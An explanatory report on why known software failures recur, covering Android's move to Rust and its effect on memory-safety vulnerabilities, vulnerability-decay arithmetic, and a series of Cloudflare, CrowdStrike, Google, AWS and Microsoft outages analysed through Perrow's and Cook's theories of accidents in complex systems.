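In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a program that failed to check addresses, which let users overwrite part of the operating system and take control of the machine. Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, complained in his 1980 Turing Award lecture that language designers had not learned to check array bounds, which his own compiler had done in the 1960s. The Morris worm spread through a buffer overflow in 1988, and in 1996 *Phrack* published a tutorial on how to exploit one.

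Memory errors were therefore public knowledge for decades, but a full remedy was available only for some kinds of software. A company writing accounting software in 1998 could have used Java. Kernel developers could use languages with bounds checks, such as Ada, but no widely used language also prevented use after free without a garbage collector. Memory errors in kernels clearly count as recurrences only from about 2015.

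In 2019 Microsoft engineers reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory errors, and that this share had hardly moved since 2006. Google found the same share among serious flaws in Chromium, the code base behind Chrome. Google (2024) calls 70% the industry norm and describes three generations of attempts to bring it down:

- *Patching* fixes flaws one at a time after somebody finds them.
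- *Mitigations* make flaws harder to exploit. A stack canary, for example, is a secret value next to the stored address. If an overflow changes the canary, the program stops before using the address.
- *Fuzzing* bombards a program with malformed input to make hidden flaws show themselves.

In Google's judgement, all three helped, but they treated symptoms and kept costing money. An outside study partly supports this view of fuzzing. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) found that the average age of memory flaws in Linux when developers fixed them followed the same trend as that of other flaws. They had expected the fuzzers that became common around 2016 to turn up a batch of old memory flaws and then catch new ones sooner. Their test would miss one benefit of fuzzing, because flaws caught before release usually don't get a CVE number.

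Experience doesn't seem to have stopped programmers from making the mistake either. Shi, Zou and colleagues tracked the OpenBSD operating system over 22 years and the Firefox browser over nine in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable, but their developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Because OpenBSD's developers are known for their attention to security, this finding weakens the case for relying on training.

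### Android's change of language

Around 2019, Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ alone, apart from bug fixes. It already used Java and Kotlin for many parts of the system, and it adopted Rust for low-level parts that programmers would otherwise have written in C++. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) counted about 1.5 million lines of Rust and reported that 21% of new low-level code was in Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put the total at roughly 5 million lines and reported that Google's own Android programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

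Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell sharply over the same period. The first two counts below come from ThreatDown, and Google projected the third from the 27 flaws counted by September.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | 36 | 24% |

In 2025 the share went below 20% for the first time.

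Memory errors' share of vulnerabilities fell partly because other kinds of flaw increased. The table implies about 70 other vulnerabilities in 2019 and 114 in 2024. Had the others stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up 34% of the total in 2024 instead of 24%. But the number of memory errors also fell by 84% while the code base grew. Its only rise was a slight one in 2023, when Google received an unusually high number of vulnerability reports.

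The change to Rust also seems to have saved time, which matters if vendors neglect security because it slows them down. Vander Stoep reports that Google's programmers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. He compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers. But Google didn't assign the work at random, and changes to tangled old C++ may be harder to make.

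### Why the old code could stay

Most of Android's low-level code was still C and C++ in 2024, so it may seem odd that memory flaws had become so much rarer. Google's explanation is that flaws in old code decay. If people find and fix a constant fraction of the remaining flaws each year, the proportion still in the code after *t* years is

e^(−t/λ)

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google's simulation uses an average of 2.5 years. After five years the proportion is e^(−2), or about 0.135, which means that five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the 4.1-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found across open-source projects, the ratio is 3.4.

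A hypothetical company's C++ programmers add 100 memory flaws a year. Testers and outside researchers find a third of the remaining flaws each year, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about 2.5 years. The total settles at 300, when the 100 flaws found each year match the 100 added. The company then writes all its new code in Rust and changes the old code only to fix flaws.

| Year after the change | Memory flaws at start of year | Found and fixed during the year |
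|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 67 |
| 3 | 133 | 44 |
| 4 | 89 | 30 |
| 5 | 59 | 20 |

The number of flaws found each year has dropped by four-fifths, although nobody has rewritten any C++. Rewriting it would have been a poor use of the programmers' time. If new C++ has 100 flaws per 100,000 lines, five-year-old C++ has about 14, so writing 100,000 new lines in Rust prevents about seven times as many flaws as translating 100,000 old lines would remove. Google's simulation is more realistic because it spreads the change over ten years while the code base doubles every six years. Memory flaws still fall in the simulation, even though the amount of C++ keeps growing.

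The same arithmetic suggests that the change of language cannot explain all of Android's improvement. If Android's programmers had stopped adding memory flaws in 2019, and flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 67 by 2022. The actual count was almost as low, at 85, although Google's programmers were still adding far more C++ than Rust in those years. New Java and Kotlin code may account for some of the difference. Google acknowledges that the results were better than its simulation and suggests that its parallel work to make the old code safer may be the reason. The further fall after 2022, when Rust had become common, fits the decay explanation better.

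Alexopoulos and colleagues provide the best independent evidence on vulnerability decay. They estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects and found that an exponential curve fitted well except for the very oldest flaws. Average lifetimes ranged from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in the network tool Tcpdump. Google cites the study as confirming that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. This overstates the result, since half the flaws had been in the code for about three years or more when developers fixed them.

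The study also found that the average age of the flaws developers fixed was rising by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them than that they were adding fewer and working through a backlog. A shrinking backlog should have changed the shape of the distribution, which stayed the same. The finding is compatible with Google's account, because these projects relied mainly on C and C++ and never stopped adding memory flaws, but it means that a project doesn't become safe just by getting older.

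A more serious difficulty is that researchers can measure the lifetimes only of flaws that somebody has found. If nobody has read an obscure driver for fifteen years, its flaws are missing from the data, and the old code appears to have fewer flaws than it does. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per release rose from roughly 500 to over 1,500, mainly because of AI-assisted searches of code that people seldom revisit. Many of the findings are minor, and the report doesn't give their ages, so they don't refute the decay model. But if a large share of them turn out to be old memory errors, Google's argument for leaving old code alone will be weaker.

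### One near-miss in five million lines

Google claims that Rust has reduced the density of memory flaws in Android more than a thousandfold. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, a buffer overflow that Google found in 2025 in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust program that decodes AVIF images. The error was in unsafe Rust. According to The Hacker News (2025), it had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and could have let an attacker run code on a phone remotely.

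Google fixed the flaw before any public release contained it. Attackers could not have exploited it on most devices, because Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with pages that crash any program that writes to them. The crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed Google's response. Google then improved the reports and began preparing training on unsafe Rust. Even a company that believes in eliminating whole classes of flaws by design still relies on mitigations and training for the cases that remain.

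One flaw in about 5 million lines is a density of 0.2 per million, while Vander Stoep puts the historical density for Android's C and C++ at nearly 1,000 per million. An estimate based on one event is very uncertain, but statisticians can say how uncertain. If flaws occur independently and the expected number is μ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

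The usual 95% interval leaves out values of μ, the expected number of flaws, that would make the observed result too surprising. If μ were below 0.025, the chance of seeing at least one flaw would be less than 2.5%. If it were above 5.6, the chance of seeing one or none would be less than 2.5%. Dividing by 5 million lines gives an interval of about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. A rate of 1,000 per million is about 900 times the upper end, so chance alone cannot explain the difference.

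Rust code is also younger than C++ code, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Most of Android's Rust dates from after 2022, and its average age is probably about two years. If flaws last 4.1 years on average, people would have found roughly 39% of those in two-year-old code, so the true density might be 2.6 times the observed one. Multiplying the upper end of the interval by 2.6 gives 2.9 flaws per million lines, and the figure for C and C++ is still more than 300 times higher. The decay model also implies that people find flaws fastest in new code, so they would already have found many in several million lines of young C++.

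The figure of 1,000 is the weakest part of the comparison. Android has tens of millions of lines of C and C++. At 1,000 memory flaws per million lines, that code would have contained tens of thousands, but Google counted only 223 in 2019. In 2022 Google had given a similar density for particular components, including those that handle media, Bluetooth and NFC, which process data from strangers and attract the most attention from attackers. Some of Android's Rust does similar work, so comparing it with risky C++ is reasonable, but the average for all Android's C++ must be much lower unless Google is counting many unpublished flaws. If the average were 30 per million, Rust would have reduced the density 150-fold, or 27-fold at the upper end of the interval.

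All these numbers come from Google, which has invested heavily in Rust. Outsiders could easily expose a large undercount of Android's vulnerabilities, because Google publishes them in monthly bulletins, but the density figure for C and C++ is hard to check because Google has not explained which code and flaws it includes.

Evidence from elsewhere is limited. In December 2025 the Linux kernel received its first CVE for Rust code. In LWN's *Quotes of the week* (2025), Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, notes that the Rust flaw only caused a crash and that the C code received 159 CVEs the same day. According to daroc's *Lines by C vs Rust* (2026), the kernel then had about 528 lines of C for every line of Rust. Rust therefore had more CVEs per line that day, though one flaw on one day is very little evidence about either language.

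Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, offers a better test. Its developers replaced the basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files with Rust versions, and hired the security company Zellic to audit them. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that Zellic found 113 problems, which led to 44 CVEs, but no memory-safety flaws. Many of the problems were old mistakes of other kinds. Several commands checked a file path and then used it a moment later, which gave an attacker time to substitute a different file. Programmers have known about this kind of flaw since the 1970s, and the old C commands had accumulated many fixes for cases like it.

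### How far others have followed

Linux accepted its first Rust code in 2022 as an experiment, which its maintainers declared a success in December 2025. daily.dev's *The state of the kernel Rust experiment* says the graphics subsystem's maintainers planned to require Rust for new drivers within a year. According to Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026), the kernel will soon drop the C version of Binder, which carries messages between programs on Android phones, and keep only the Rust one.

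Botmonster Tech counts 120,019 lines of Rust in Linux 7.3, only 0.39% of the kernel, and more than half of that is code imported from other Rust projects. Between versions 6.18 and 6.19, the kernel gained about 181,000 lines of C and 53,000 of Rust, and most of that Rust was also imported. Linux therefore hasn't yet made the change that Android made to its new code, and when it does, the benefit will probably arrive more slowly. Flaws in Linux last 4.7 years on average, so new code would have only about 2.9 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code.

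Kroah-Hartman's expert estimate is that Rust would have caught about 80% of the Linux kernel's past CVEs. It's FOSS's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!* (2026) links this estimate to a proposal, still in development, to make programmers check data from outside the kernel before using it. The estimate covers more than memory errors, since Rust can also catch some mistakes in locking and error handling. Torvalds is less impressed and says that Rust fixes only a few easy bugs. Both agree that logic errors will remain, but they disagree about how much of the kernel's trouble comes from simpler mistakes.

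The developers of systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux computers, are also changing new code first. They now accept new programs in Rust but are not converting their existing C code, according to *Systemd Wants Rust in, But its Core Will Have to Wait* (Rudra, 2026).

Microsoft put Rust into test versions of the Windows kernel in 2023. In September 2026 it announced that Rust had become a "Tier-1" language, with the same internal support as C++ and C#. Victor Ciura, a Microsoft engineer, writes in the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft* that more than 100 of the company's code repositories now use its new Rust compiler technology, but C++ "still dominates". According to Botmonster Tech, a teardown of Windows 11 found Rust in only six components, one of them made by another company.

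The security company Check Point found that a malformed image could make one of the Rust components in the Windows kernel try to read outside an array. Rust's bounds check caught the error and stopped the component, but because it was running in the kernel, the whole computer crashed. A crash is much better than letting an attacker take over the machine, but it is still a failure. Rust alone would therefore not necessarily have prevented the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which began with an out-of-bounds read in a Windows driver.

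Governments have encouraged the change without requiring it. The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in 2022. In December 2023, CISA and agencies in several other countries asked manufacturers to publish roadmaps for eliminating memory errors. CISA and the FBI later set 1 January 2026 as the target date for publishing roadmaps for products written in unsafe languages. A company can publish a roadmap without changing much code.

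### Translating old code automatically

Google's argument for leaving old code alone depends on rewriting being expensive, and AI may be changing that. Botmonster Tech reports that AI agents converted 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to Rust in eleven days. Bun was originally written in Zig, which allows memory errors. By comparison, Microsoft took about six months to move 154,000 lines of its text-drawing software from C++. GitHub converted more than 800,000 lines in three months, but the original was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, so that project is not evidence about removing memory errors.

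C is harder to translate well than these speeds suggest. A tool can convert C into Rust mechanically by keeping every pointer as it was, but the result consists largely of unsafe blocks, and most of the original memory errors survive. To produce safe Rust, the translator has to work out which part of the program owns each piece of memory and how long each borrowed reference must last. C code doesn't contain this information, and for some programs no consistent answer exists. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called TRACTOR to automate the translation of C into Rust as a skilled programmer would write it.

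Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, wrote in December 2025 that he wanted to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ code by 2030, with one engineer converting a million lines a month. Techzine's *Microsoft engineer says Windows isn't being rewritten to Rust with AI* describes the method as combining AI agents with algorithmic analysis of the code. Hunt soon clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in this way.

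A fast translation also needs a reliable way to check that the new program behaves like the old one. The Rust compiler can confirm that the safe parts contain no use after free, but it can't check whether a command still deletes the right file. Developers depend on tests for that, and old C programs often have few tests for the rare cases that earlier programmers learned about from failures. Ubuntu's experience suggests that a rewrite is most likely to get these cases wrong.

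## Cloud outages and the view that complex systems repeat old patterns in new forms

On 18 November 2025, a program that Cloudflare's engineers had written in Rust crashed, without any memory error, because it received a file longer than it could handle. All of Cloudflare's servers had received the same file. These servers carry traffic between a large share of the world's websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and speeding up delivery, so many of those websites were unreachable for about three hours.

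People who study complex systems find such failures unsurprising. Their ideas come largely from older fields, such as nuclear power and medicine.

### Perrow and Cook on accidents without a single cause

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied cooling water stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened, as it should, but stuck open. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

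In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two properties together make such accidents inevitable. One is *interactive complexity*, where parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The other is *tight coupling*, where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since colleagues can cover for a sick lecturer next week. Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts that can fail. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant.

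Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied medical accidents, made a similar argument in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He wrote that complex systems always contain many flaws, most of which do no harm because other defences hold. A disaster takes several flaws at once, so Cook thought it was a mistake to look for a single root cause. The mix of flaws also shifts over time, because every change to a system, including a repair, can add new ones. Resilience engineers such as David Woods and Erik Hollnagel conclude that organisations should do more to help staff notice and handle surprises.

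Suppose a system has 100 hidden faults and any three together could cause an outage. There are 161,700 sets of three. If engineers repair the three faults behind one outage, 147,440 sets remain, a reduction of only 9%. But if they repair 30 faults, only 54,740 sets remain, so removing 30% of the faults removes 66% of the dangerous combinations. Repairs therefore work well unless new releases add faults as fast as engineers remove them, which may happen in a company that changes its software every few minutes.

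Critics of Perrow point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have run for long periods with few serious accidents. His theory is also hard to test, because almost any accident looks like a surprising combination of failures when described in enough detail. A fairer test for software is whether a company's later outages have causes that its earlier repairs should have removed.

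### Blameless post-mortems

In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's reliability engineers described how they learn from outages. Teams decide in advance which incidents require a post-mortem. Typical triggers are any data loss, downtime beyond a set limit, and failures that monitoring missed.

The writer of a postmortem assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. If an engineer typed a command that deleted the wrong database, the writer asks why the tool accepted the command and why the two databases had such similar names. The writer avoids blame because people who expect punishment hide what they did, and the company then fixes the wrong thing. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team files each follow-up action in the same tracking system as its other work.

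Reviewing an outage without blaming individuals helps a company find out what happened, but a manager still has to assign staff to the repairs instead of new features.

### The firewall rule of 2019

Cloudflare publishes some of the most detailed post-mortems in the industry, so outsiders can follow its repairs over several years. Its chief technology officer at the time, Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, described how an engineer released a new firewall rule at 13:42 UTC to detect cross-site scripting. The rule contained a regular expression whose troublesome part amounted to `.*.*=.*`, or any text, then any text, then an equals sign, then any text. When a request contains no equals sign, the matching program tries every combination of lengths for the first two pieces of text before it gives up. For a request of *n* characters there are

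(n + 1)(n + 2) / 2

combinations, or about half a million for 1,000 characters. Cloudflare's processors soon had no time for anything else.

Cloudflare normally released new software in stages, first to its own employees, then to some non-paying customers, and then to three test locations. It exempted firewall rules so that it could block new attacks quickly. Its distribution system, Quicksilver, usually delivered a change to every machine in under three seconds. After one such rule was released, about 80% of traffic disappeared. Engineers traced the problem to the firewall within 18 minutes, but they could not log in to their own control panel because the login service also ran on Cloudflare. They got around this and switched the firewall off, and traffic recovered 27 minutes after the release.

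Graham-Cumming listed 11 contributing factors. A few weeks earlier, an engineer had mistakenly removed a limit on processor use during work meant to make the firewall use less processor time. The tests checked whether rules caught attacks but not how long the rules took to run. Some staff had lost their access because a security feature disabled credentials they rarely used. He warned, much as Cook had, that settling on a single root cause "may obscure the reality". He still concluded that Cloudflare's changes meant such an outage would "never recur".

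Cloudflare's repairs differed in how broadly they protected against failure. Engineers inspected all 3,868 existing rules, which could fix only individual instances. They also planned to switch to a matching program with a guaranteed limit on running time, which would eliminate runaway expressions as a class. Cloudflare also promised to release firewall rules in stages, except during an active attack. This would limit the damage from almost any bad rule, whatever its flaw, but it applied only to firewall rules.

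### Two more unstaged changes in 2025

Cloudflare (2025) described the outage of 18 November as its worst since 2019. It developed in four steps:

1. Engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of tables that had been hidden from them.
2. Another program regularly asked this database for a list of "features", the traits by which Cloudflare's software tells automated visitors from people. Its query did not specify which set of tables it meant, so it now received duplicates.
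3. The program wrote the list to a file, which Cloudflare sent to its whole network every few minutes.
4. The software that handles traffic had room for 200 features, and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit. The Rust code had no instructions for that error, so it stopped, and visitors saw error pages.

Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part had answered the query, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence. Changing the database gradually made the fault harder to diagnose, and it didn't limit the damage because Cloudflare didn't release the resulting files gradually too.

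The next outage came 17 days later. As Cloudflare (2025) explained, engineers were protecting customers from a serious new flaw in React by increasing how much of each request the firewall could examine. They released this change in stages. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a kill switch, using a separate system that sent the instruction to every server within seconds. Cloudflare had never used the kill switch on the type of rule that ran the tool. The software correctly skipped the rule, but failed when it then looked for the rule's results, which did not exist. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

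The faulty code was in Lua, a language with weak type checks, and had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare's newer Rust version, which had failed in November, did not have this fault, so it worked in December. Cloudflare's planned repairs after the November outage had included more kill switches.

Cloudflare said the changes it planned after the November outage would have helped, but it had not finished them. Seventeen days is very little time to rebuild a worldwide distribution system, but the six years before that are harder to excuse. In 2019 Cloudflare identified the lack of a staged rollout as a cause of an outage. It then introduced staged rollouts for firewall rules but kept sending other kinds of configuration everywhere at once.

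### Repairs that went wrong

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published on 19 December, set out a programme that took priority over all other work. Configuration changes would go through the same stages as software. Each part of the network would have to cope with bad data from the others. Staff would get emergency access that did not depend on Cloudflare's own services. The company gave itself until the end of March 2026.

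In January 2026, Cloudflare repeated a kind of failure that it had already had in 2020 and described in a published post-mortem. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes an automated change to a router in Miami. Networks use a system called BGP to announce which internet addresses they can reach. One of the router's rules was to announce the internal routes on a particular list. The change deleted the list but left the rest of the rule, which then applied to all internal routes. For 25 minutes the router offered to carry traffic for networks such as Meta's, which it was not equipped to do. Herdes and Strickx call the incident "very similar" to the 2020 outage, when an engineer removed a list from a rule on an Atlanta router.

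The other incident came from the repair programme itself. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces them to other networks. Staff used to remove unwanted blocks by hand, which was risky, so an engineer automated the job. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the new program was supposed to fetch the blocks awaiting deletion. Its request included `pending_delete` without a value. Because the value was missing, the server returned every customer's blocks, and the program began to delete them.

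An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses. Restoring them took much longer, because the program had also erased some customers' settings. Tuber and Trumic say the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes in total, though the start and end times in their timeline are an hour closer together than that. Laravel (2026), whose hosting service depended on these addresses, reported about three and a quarter hours of disruption.

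*Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about how complex software fails, pointed out that a system intended to improve reliability had contributed to the outage. This resembles the accident Perrow described at the Fermi 1 reactor, where a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. But the program deleted blocks gradually, so three-quarters of them survived, which supports Cloudflare's belief in gradual change.

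The faults of November, January and February all involved a missing condition. Without it, the software selected all tables in November, all internal routes in January and all customers' blocks in February. Cloudflare described the faults separately and did not point out this similarity. Requiring an explicit scope would have prevented all three, but engineers would have to build that requirement separately for databases, routers and the address service. Missing conditions are therefore a family of classes, like injection in general. Herdes and Strickx promised a check for empty terms in routing rules, but it would not have stopped the February deletions even if Cloudflare had finished it within days.

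### What Cloudflare built, and its record since

By spring 2026 Cloudflare had declared the programme complete. Its main product was Snapstone, a system that bundles configuration changes, releases them step by step and automatically reverses the changes if it finds errors. If servers receive a file they cannot read, they now keep using the previous one. Staff have backup ways into 18 important internal services, and more than 200 employees practised using them on 7 April.

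Cloudflare also wrote a binding set of programming rules, the Codex. One of them bans the Rust shortcut that stopped the servers in November, except in tests and build scripts. AI reviewers check each change against the rules and request an extra human review if something seems wrong. Cloudflare believes these rules would have caught the faults behind both the November and December outages before release, though the AI reviewers may miss some faults. Snapstone is the more important repair, because it limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought of. But Cloudflare says only that "in most cases" its own configuration changes no longer go out instantly, and any exceptions could matter a great deal.

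The lack of another worldwide outage since then is weak evidence that the repairs work. Cloudflare had three such outages between July 2019 and December 2025, or about 0.47 a year. If that rate had not changed, the expected number in the seven months from May to early December 2026 would be 0.27, and the chance of none would be

e^(−0.27) ≈ 0.76

So the network would probably have got through those months even without the repairs. At the old rate, more than six quiet years would have to pass before chance became an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

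Smaller incidents are common enough to provide more evidence. Cloudflare wrote up at least eight of its own between 21 March 2025 and 20 February 2026. As of 25 October 2026, its list of outage reports contained none from the following eight months. At a rate of eight a year, the chance of eight months without a report is below 1%, so luck is a poor explanation, even though outages tend to cluster. Either Cloudflare has had fewer incidents or it has written fewer of them up. The list does omit the January route leak. Still, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes only one Cloudflare outage, the one in February.

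*Cloudflare* (2026), an outages.live page that collects status notices, records a partial outage of Cloudflare's dashboard and related services on 26 November that did not affect the delivery of cached files. The site also records a disruption in seven Indian cities on 18 November. Neither notice gives a cause. Cloudflare's dashboard had also failed in September 2025, so the 26 November outage could be a repeat, but nobody outside the company can tell yet.

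### CrowdStrike, Google, Amazon and Microsoft

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells software that monitors Windows computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a file of new detection rules. The rules used 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, and it crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million machines, and people had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but the rule files went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing the rule files in stages too.

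Google's incident report describes a cloud outage on 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to the system that checks whether customers' requests are allowed. It released this code region by region, but the faulty part ran only for a certain kind of policy, and none existed yet. On 12 June somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed everywhere. Most regions recovered fairly quickly. In Iowa, the restarting programs all requested data from the same database at once and overloaded it, which delayed recovery there for up to two hours and 40 minutes.

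The Amazon Web Services outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a conflict between two copies of an automated program, not with a software release. Both copies were updating the address record of a database service in Virginia. One was running late and overwrote a newer plan for the record with an old one. The other then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the record empty, so other services could not find the database. Amazon repaired the record within about three hours, but the backlog disrupted other services for most of the day.

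Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 fits Perrow's theory best. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that it lasted almost 24 hours, during which most users of the Exchange Online email service could not reach their mailboxes. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the defect came in a July update that passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months. The tests had concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder.

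Maintenance had reduced the number of available servers when traffic from the Teams chat service moved onto the same machines and North American use reached its daily peak. Microsoft (2026) stressed in its final report that this combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect. When one server froze, its traffic moved to the next, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change could not quickly undo one that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update.

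| Outage | What set it off | Would releasing the change in stages have contained it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Firewall rule | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | File of detection rules | Yes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy with blank fields | Yes, if Google had staged policies as well as code |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Two automated programs out of step | No, since nobody had released anything |
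| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Oversized feature file | Yes, if Cloudflare had staged the file |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Kill switch | Yes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Clean-up program | Gradual deletion did limit it |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Heavy load on a hidden defect | Probably not |

These are famous cases, so the proportions mean little. But the five outages that staging would have contained are very similar. Although each company already released its programs with some caution, it sent out rules, settings or data instantly because it regarded them as safer than code. Each time, that decision turned a new mistake into a worldwide outage. Cloudflare had published the remedy in 2019, so the later four outages count as recurrences under the test of a single known remedy.

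This finding is less damaging to Perrow than it may seem, because a staged rollout loosens the coupling that he blamed. His followers and the advocates of safer design can agree on it, but they would still disagree about whether the added safeguards cause as much trouble as they prevent. They certainly cause some. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, failed for eight hours in October 2025 because a software defect let a faulty configuration past the safety checks. At Cloudflare the trade-off looks favourable so far, since the February outage hit a quarter of the address blocks in one product, while the November one stopped most of the company's traffic.

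The slow recoveries follow an older pattern. At Google, Amazon and Microsoft, work that had piled up overwhelmed the system again as engineers tried to restore it. Researchers call this a *metastable failure*, because the overload continues after its original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) attributes at least four of 15 major Amazon outages over a decade to it. Engineers know several defences, such as having servers refuse work they cannot finish and programs wait longer before each retry. But these defences have to be applied in thousands of places, and engineers may discover a weak spot only in an emergency.

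Security work creates much of the pressure to skip stages. The 2019 firewall rule, CrowdStrike's file and both of Cloudflare's 2025 changes all had to do with keeping up with attackers. In *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, Deutscher (2026) reports that the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked a cluster of outages in November 2026 to companies patching on a much larger scale, now that AI finds so many flaws. The explanation is plausible in general but fits the best-documented cases poorly. Microsoft's defect was months old, and the US aviation authority blamed a router for the disruption that led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. Cloudflare has concluded that it rarely needs to change its whole network within seconds.

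### Evidence on post-mortems and repeats

Google has published figures from thousands of its post-mortems between 2010 and 2017. New software releases triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes another 31%. These figures show where safeguards would be most useful, but they don't prove that Google repeated the same failures, since most things that happen to a working system are changes of some kind.

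Chen and colleagues at Microsoft come closer to measuring repetition in a 2024 paper on diagnosing incidents automatically. They sorted 653 incidents from one year of an email service by root cause, and about a quarter had a cause that had not appeared before in the data. The repeats are only limited evidence that known failures keep returning, because nearly 94% of them came within 20 days. Many were probably the same problem recurring before anyone had finished fixing it, as happened in Cloudflare's December outage.

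No large cloud company seems to publish what share of its post-mortem actions it completes. Cloudflare acknowledged a backlog of preventive work, which it said it had made more visible inside the company. Microsoft's repairs after November 2026 run into 2027, and 365Fanatic notes that some have no date.

No one has run a controlled comparison of software companies with and without blameless post-mortems. The nearest evidence is a 2013 review by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli that combined 46 samples of people who had or had not discussed their performance after a task. Good debriefs improved later performance by about 20 to 25%. Most of these people repeated similar tasks soon afterwards, which is much easier than preventing a rare failure several years later.

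### Outages per unit of use

A defender of the industry can reply that famous outages give the wrong impression, because people rely on cloud services far more than they did. The Uptime Institute's annual survey of data-centre operators found that the share who had suffered an outage in the previous three years fell from 78% in 2020 to 53% in 2024. Power failures are the leading cause of serious outages in these surveys, so much of the improvement may have come from better electrical equipment. Haranas quotes a newer Uptime figure, that 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, but this doesn't measure how often outages happen.

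Based on Cloudflare's own timelines, these three outages add up to roughly 216 minutes of downtime in 6.4 years, or about 34 minutes a year. Few small companies running their own servers could do as well. The 2019 outage lasted 27 minutes, and the worst part of the November outage lasted about 182. The December outage lasted 25 minutes and affected 28% of traffic, which is equivalent to seven minutes for all traffic. The estimate treats the first two outages as total and leaves out smaller incidents.

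Growth in use does not by itself improve this figure. If traffic doubles, a worldwide outage of the same length blocks twice as many requests, so the risk to each request stays the same. The record looks better when measured by outages per change. Quicksilver was already distributing about 350 changes a second in 2019, or roughly 11 billion a year, and hardly any did serious harm.

But averages like these don't show how many customers lose service at the same time. If a thousand shops each lose an hour on different days, shoppers can go elsewhere, but they may have nowhere else to go if all the shops use one provider and lose the same hour. The large providers also depend on each other. When Google's cloud failed on 12 June 2025, several Cloudflare services went down for up to two hours and 28 minutes, because Cloudflare kept some of their data with Google.

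## Why a fix often reaches one bug and not the class

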